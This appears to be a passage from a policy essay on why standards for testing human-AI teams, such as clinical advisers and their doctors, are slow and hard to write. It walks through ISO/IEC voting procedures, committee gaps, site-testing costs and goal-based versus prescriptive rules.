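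Employers could adopt this rule without waiting for new legislation. The amended AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI. A doctors' union could therefore negotiate a clause that bars the hospital from disciplining a doctor for missing an error until it has tested how many of her colleagues would have caught it.

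## Why such standards are hard to write and agree

The standards described so far don't contain a test that a hospital could give its doctors before disciplining one of them, so a union that wants this testing also has to negotiate the test itself. A committee would normally need several years to write such a test. The committee would also need facts about people and machines that researchers have only begun to collect.

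### From proposal to final vote

ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the first part of their Directives, which this year became a single set of rules for both organisations. Suppose BSI proposes a standard for testing clinical advisers together with the doctors who use them. The proposal goes to a committee of national bodies, where participating members must vote and others only observe. At least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and at least four or five of those supporters, depending on the committee's size, must also nominate experts to do the work.

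A working group of these experts writes a draft. National bodies comment on it, and the committee has to answer every comment. The chair decides when there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, may then vote on the draft, and they usually vote again on the final text.

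| Stage | What happens | Default time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether to start and who will help | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | None set |
| Committee | National bodies comment until the chair finds consensus | 8 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and can still ask for technical changes | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |

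These periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing and revising. A committee can shorten this by skipping the committee stage or, if the enquiry vote leads to no technical changes, the final vote.

In both votes on the full text, at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. Abstentions don't count. If the only voters are 20 participating members, six of them can block a standard that the other 14 want.

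Nobody can make technical changes to a standard during the final vote. IEC (2026) lists the third edition of IEC 61508 at this stage, so a national body that wanted a rule on advisory software could only vote against the whole text or save its comment for the next revision.

### Who does the writing

National bodies are supposed to consider all relevant interests in their country. The experts they nominate act in a personal capacity. Industry associations, user groups and scientific societies can also send representatives, who may comment but not vote.

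In Britain, the BSI subcommittee GEL/65/1 prepares the national position on IEC 61508. The 61508 Association, among other organisations, nominates members of the subcommittee, and it also cooperates on schemes for assessing whether companies conform to the standard. People who build and certify safety systems are useful on a committee because they know which requirements are practical, but this arrangement also gives one industry influence over both the rules and how assessors check them.

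ISO/IEC count experts' time as part of the cost of a standard. A nurse could join a working group, but a manufacturer can usually spare an engineer for three years of meetings more easily than a ward can spare a nurse.

### Separate committees

At least four international committees deal with some part of a human-machine team. The last column shows what each could contribute to the invented chemical plant, where software advises an operator and an automatic trip provides a second layer of protection.

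| Committee | Documents | Contribution at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| IEC SC 65A, functional safety | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 | How rarely the trip may fail |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, AI | TR 5469, TS 22440 | How to verify the adviser's model |
| ISO/TC 159, ergonomics | ISO 9241 series | Whether the operator can use the display |
| IEC TC 56, dependability | IEC 62508 | How to estimate the operator's error rate |

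How often operators follow wrong advice depends on the model, the display, the operator and the plant together. The functional safety committee can leave this to human factors specialists, the AI committee to whoever uses the model, and the ergonomics committee to safety engineers. Each decision would be reasonable on its own, but if all three committees made it, none of them would address the problem.

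National committees are often separate as well. GEL/65/1 handles IEC 61508 in Britain, but ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part of TS 22440 went to BSI's AI committee. The scope of that work lists three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and in the design or verification of safety functions. None of these clearly covers software that only advises a person.

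The division of subjects between committees only partly explains the gap. The 61508 Association's description of GEL/65/1 lists human factors among its subjects, so the functional safety committee could have written detailed requirements. Committees can also set up joint working groups, but the one writing TS 22440 belongs to the AI and functional safety committees, so ergonomics specialists will take part only if someone nominates them.

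### What people do well

A standard for teams should protect what people contribute to safety as well as limit their errors. Neogi and colleagues say that researchers have limited data on how people succeed and limited understanding of how the division of work affects their success. A committee could still write that new automation shall not reduce a pilot's ability to handle unforeseen faults. To check this, an assessor would need to know how well pilots handle such faults now, and to choose test faults that neither the designers nor the pilots had foreseen. If the committee published a list of faults, manufacturers would train pilots for those faults.

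Specialists also disagree about the goal of automation. Neogi and colleagues ask whether people in aviation want the safest division of work between people and machines, or have already assumed that full autonomy is the goal. A committee seeking the safest division would require pilots to keep practising and taking part, while one working towards full autonomy might regard pilots as a temporary safeguard and see little point in lasting rules about them.

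Disputes over vocabulary can also delay standards. Assaad's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* summarises a 2024 workshop where Australian specialists from defence, industry and universities thought that disagreement over the meaning of "trust" was holding up practical work. This was only the participants' opinion, but committees have to agree on terms before they can write requirements. They could avoid this dispute by leaving the word out and specifying how often people should follow a machine's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

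### One product, many workplaces

Suppose two hospitals buy the same certified adviser, which is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. At the first hospital, doctors accept 20 per cent of its wrong answers and replace 2 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones. The second hospital has fewer senior staff, and its doctors accept 60 per cent of the wrong answers and replace 4 per cent of the right ones. By the earlier formula, the first team is wrong in 2.9 per cent of cases and the second in 6.8 per cent.

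These figures are invented, but local conditions clearly mattered in Penda's clinics, where the rate of unresolved alerts roughly halved after changes to the tool and working habits. They can matter even within one flight. Neogi and colleagues report that a learning co-pilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn different preferences for different phases.

A committee could require tests at several sites. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least nine sites in ten meet a limit, an assessor would have to test 29 sites chosen at random, and all of them would have to pass. If each test needed 60 nurses, the manufacturer would have to find 1,740. The committee could instead require every workplace to run its own test, which would move the cost from the manufacturer to the hospitals.

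### Models without a fixed task

Safety engineers normally start with a defined task in a defined setting. Burton and McDermid limit their proposals to AI that has both, and say that more general systems need much more research and public debate. They also note that some tasks are easier to assure than others. For example, reading a speed limit sign to warn a driver involves less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians for a self-driving car in a city.

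GPT-4o, the model behind Penda's AI Consult tool, has no such task. People can use it to check a patient's notes, draft a letter or write code, so nobody can list all the situations in which it has to be right. A committee can avoid part of this problem by writing rules for the product instead of the model. AI Consult has a stated purpose, known users and three possible signals, and Penda can test it against those.

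This doesn't work for a general chatbot that an operator keeps open beside the plant's alarm screen. She decides what to ask it, and no manufacturer has declared it suitable for emergencies. Any rule would have to apply to her employer, who may not know she uses it.

### Assessors and data

An assessor of AI Consult would need knowledge of both machine learning and human factors to judge whether the test records represent Penda's patients and whether the trials with clinical officers were realistic. The evidence that few people have both kinds of knowledge is indirect. ISO and IEC let a committee ask to start a project with fewer participating countries than usual if only a few have the necessary knowledge, and they encourage national bodies without expert input to abstain.

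The third edition of IEC 61508 may make the shortage worse. IEC is adding requirements for the independence of functional safety assurance and more detailed requirements for competence. Both are sensible, but each reduces the number of people who qualify. Two specialists could assess a product together, as long as neither assumes the other is examining how users respond.

Manufacturers hold much of the data that committees and assessors need. Burton and McDermid wrote in 2023 that they knew of no public data showing that car makers monitored and corrected their safety arguments once the cars were in use. A company that finds drivers often miss its warning has a reason to keep that result private and to oppose a pass mark that its product would fail.

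Weak rules don't always suit manufacturers, because a clear standard can protect a careful company from a cheaper rival. Assaad gives the example of ANCAP, whose voluntary crash ratings encourage car makers in Australia and New Zealand to compete on safety. Car buyers can compare these ratings, but hospitals have no similar figure for how often doctors catch an adviser's errors, so a company that did well on this would find it hard to profit from it.

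### Sixteen years and seven weeks

IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508 in 2010, and the vote on the third closes in November 2026, more than sixteen years later. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, found in 2026 that the leading model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The default periods for votes and comments alone add up to more than five times that length.

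ISO/IEC's procedure doesn't require sixteen years. It automatically removes a project from the work programme if the project hasn't reached the final vote within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. But even in 36 months, about 22 models could take the lead at the median pace Epoch reports.

Standards work on AI has also been delayed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, came out seven months late, although it contains no requirements. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered the part of TS 22440 that will contain requirements, so under the general limit, it has until May 2027 to reach the final vote.

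The comparison with Epoch's figure exaggerates the problem, because a hospital doesn't replace its adviser whenever another model takes the lead. Some knowledge about people also lasts. Designers still face the problems of passive monitoring and lost practice that Fitts and Bainbridge described decades ago. A method for testing doctors with wrong advice could therefore outlast many models, though each new version would need its own test.

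### Whether to wait for the research

Neogi and colleagues, most of them at NASA, regard standards as crucial for new kinds of teams. But they conclude that "it is impossible to create standards before the fundamental research is performed", because until then nobody can be sure what knowledge a standard should contain.

The four-second pilot response assumed for the 737 MAX supports their caution, because engineers can use a number from an official document without asking where it came from. A weak standard can also protect the companies that follow it. Burton and McDermid say that courts can treat published safety standards as minimum good practice when deciding who is liable.

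The case for acting now is that people already use these systems. Without a common test, each hospital must invent its own or go without. Burton and McDermid describe three choices for regulators when standards lag behind. Regulators can apply existing standards, restricting what the system does or where it operates if necessary. They can accept other evidence of equivalent safety, which is easier if an outcome-based standard states what the system must achieve and leaves the method to the manufacturer. The third choice is to prohibit the system.

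Authorities have already written rules for automated driving despite incomplete knowledge. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles combines fixed test scenarios with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and reporting from the road. According to Burton and McDermid, it sets a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events an hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars met this target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a hazardous event. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would need more than eight years to drive that long. Authorities can therefore agree on a goal early, but they may have to approve vehicles long before anyone can confirm that the vehicles meet it.

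Goal-based rules also leave the hardest judgements to the assessor. If nobody knows how to measure a pilot's ability to handle unforeseen events, a manufacturer can write a persuasive safety case that no assessor can check. Burton and McDermid accept that some uncertainty will remain, and want stricter conditions of use and monitoring to compensate.

Neogi and colleagues are right about performance limits for new roles, such as one person supervising several aircraft, but their claim doesn't hold for every kind of standard. A committee can require manufacturers to measure how often doctors accept wrong advice without already knowing the answer, and such a requirement would produce some of the missing research. Neogi and colleagues themselves call for methodical, reproducible ways to evaluate teams and for planned data collection when new aircraft enter service.

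### What each kind of rule requires

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a committee wants to write. The examples in the table are invented rules for the sepsis adviser.

| Approach | Example | What someone has to know first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Doctors shall have at least 30 seconds to review each dose | That 30 seconds is enough on every ward | A wrong number spreads everywhere |
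| Goal-based rule | At most 1 patient in 400 shall receive an unsafe dose because of the adviser | Which risk is tolerable and how to measure it | Assessors may accept a poor argument |
| Interim specification | Makers shall give 40 doctors wrong advice and publish the results | Which test distinguishes good designs from bad ones | Companies can ignore it |
| Supervised trial | One hospital may use the adviser while a pharmacist checks every dose | The worst likely harm and how to stop it in time | The results may not apply elsewhere |

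Prescriptive rules work well where the right answer doesn't depend on how people behave. For example, a committee could already adopt the rule that protects a nurse's pause on the insulin pump. Inspectors can easily check prescriptive rules, and a small company knows when it has done enough to comply. A goal-based rule gives a company more freedom to adopt new technology, but the company has to pay for an argument that it has met the goal and find someone competent to judge that argument.

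An interim specification suits a test method that has no agreed pass mark yet. ISO and IEC let a committee publish a working draft in this form, or a later draft that fails to win enough votes. They also don't count time spent on tests in several laboratories towards the overall development time. They probably meant this exemption for ordinary laboratory methods, but a committee might use it to try out a team test in several simulated wards.

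Supervised trials require the least general knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration already grants waivers for some operations in which one person is responsible for several small drones, and for each waiver it has to understand only that operation. This takes considerable time and expertise, according to Neogi and colleagues, and a waiver doesn't become a requirement for anyone else. A trial also needs someone who can step in before serious harm occurs. A pharmacist can stop an unsafe dose, but a supervisor may be unable to do anything about some aircraft faults.
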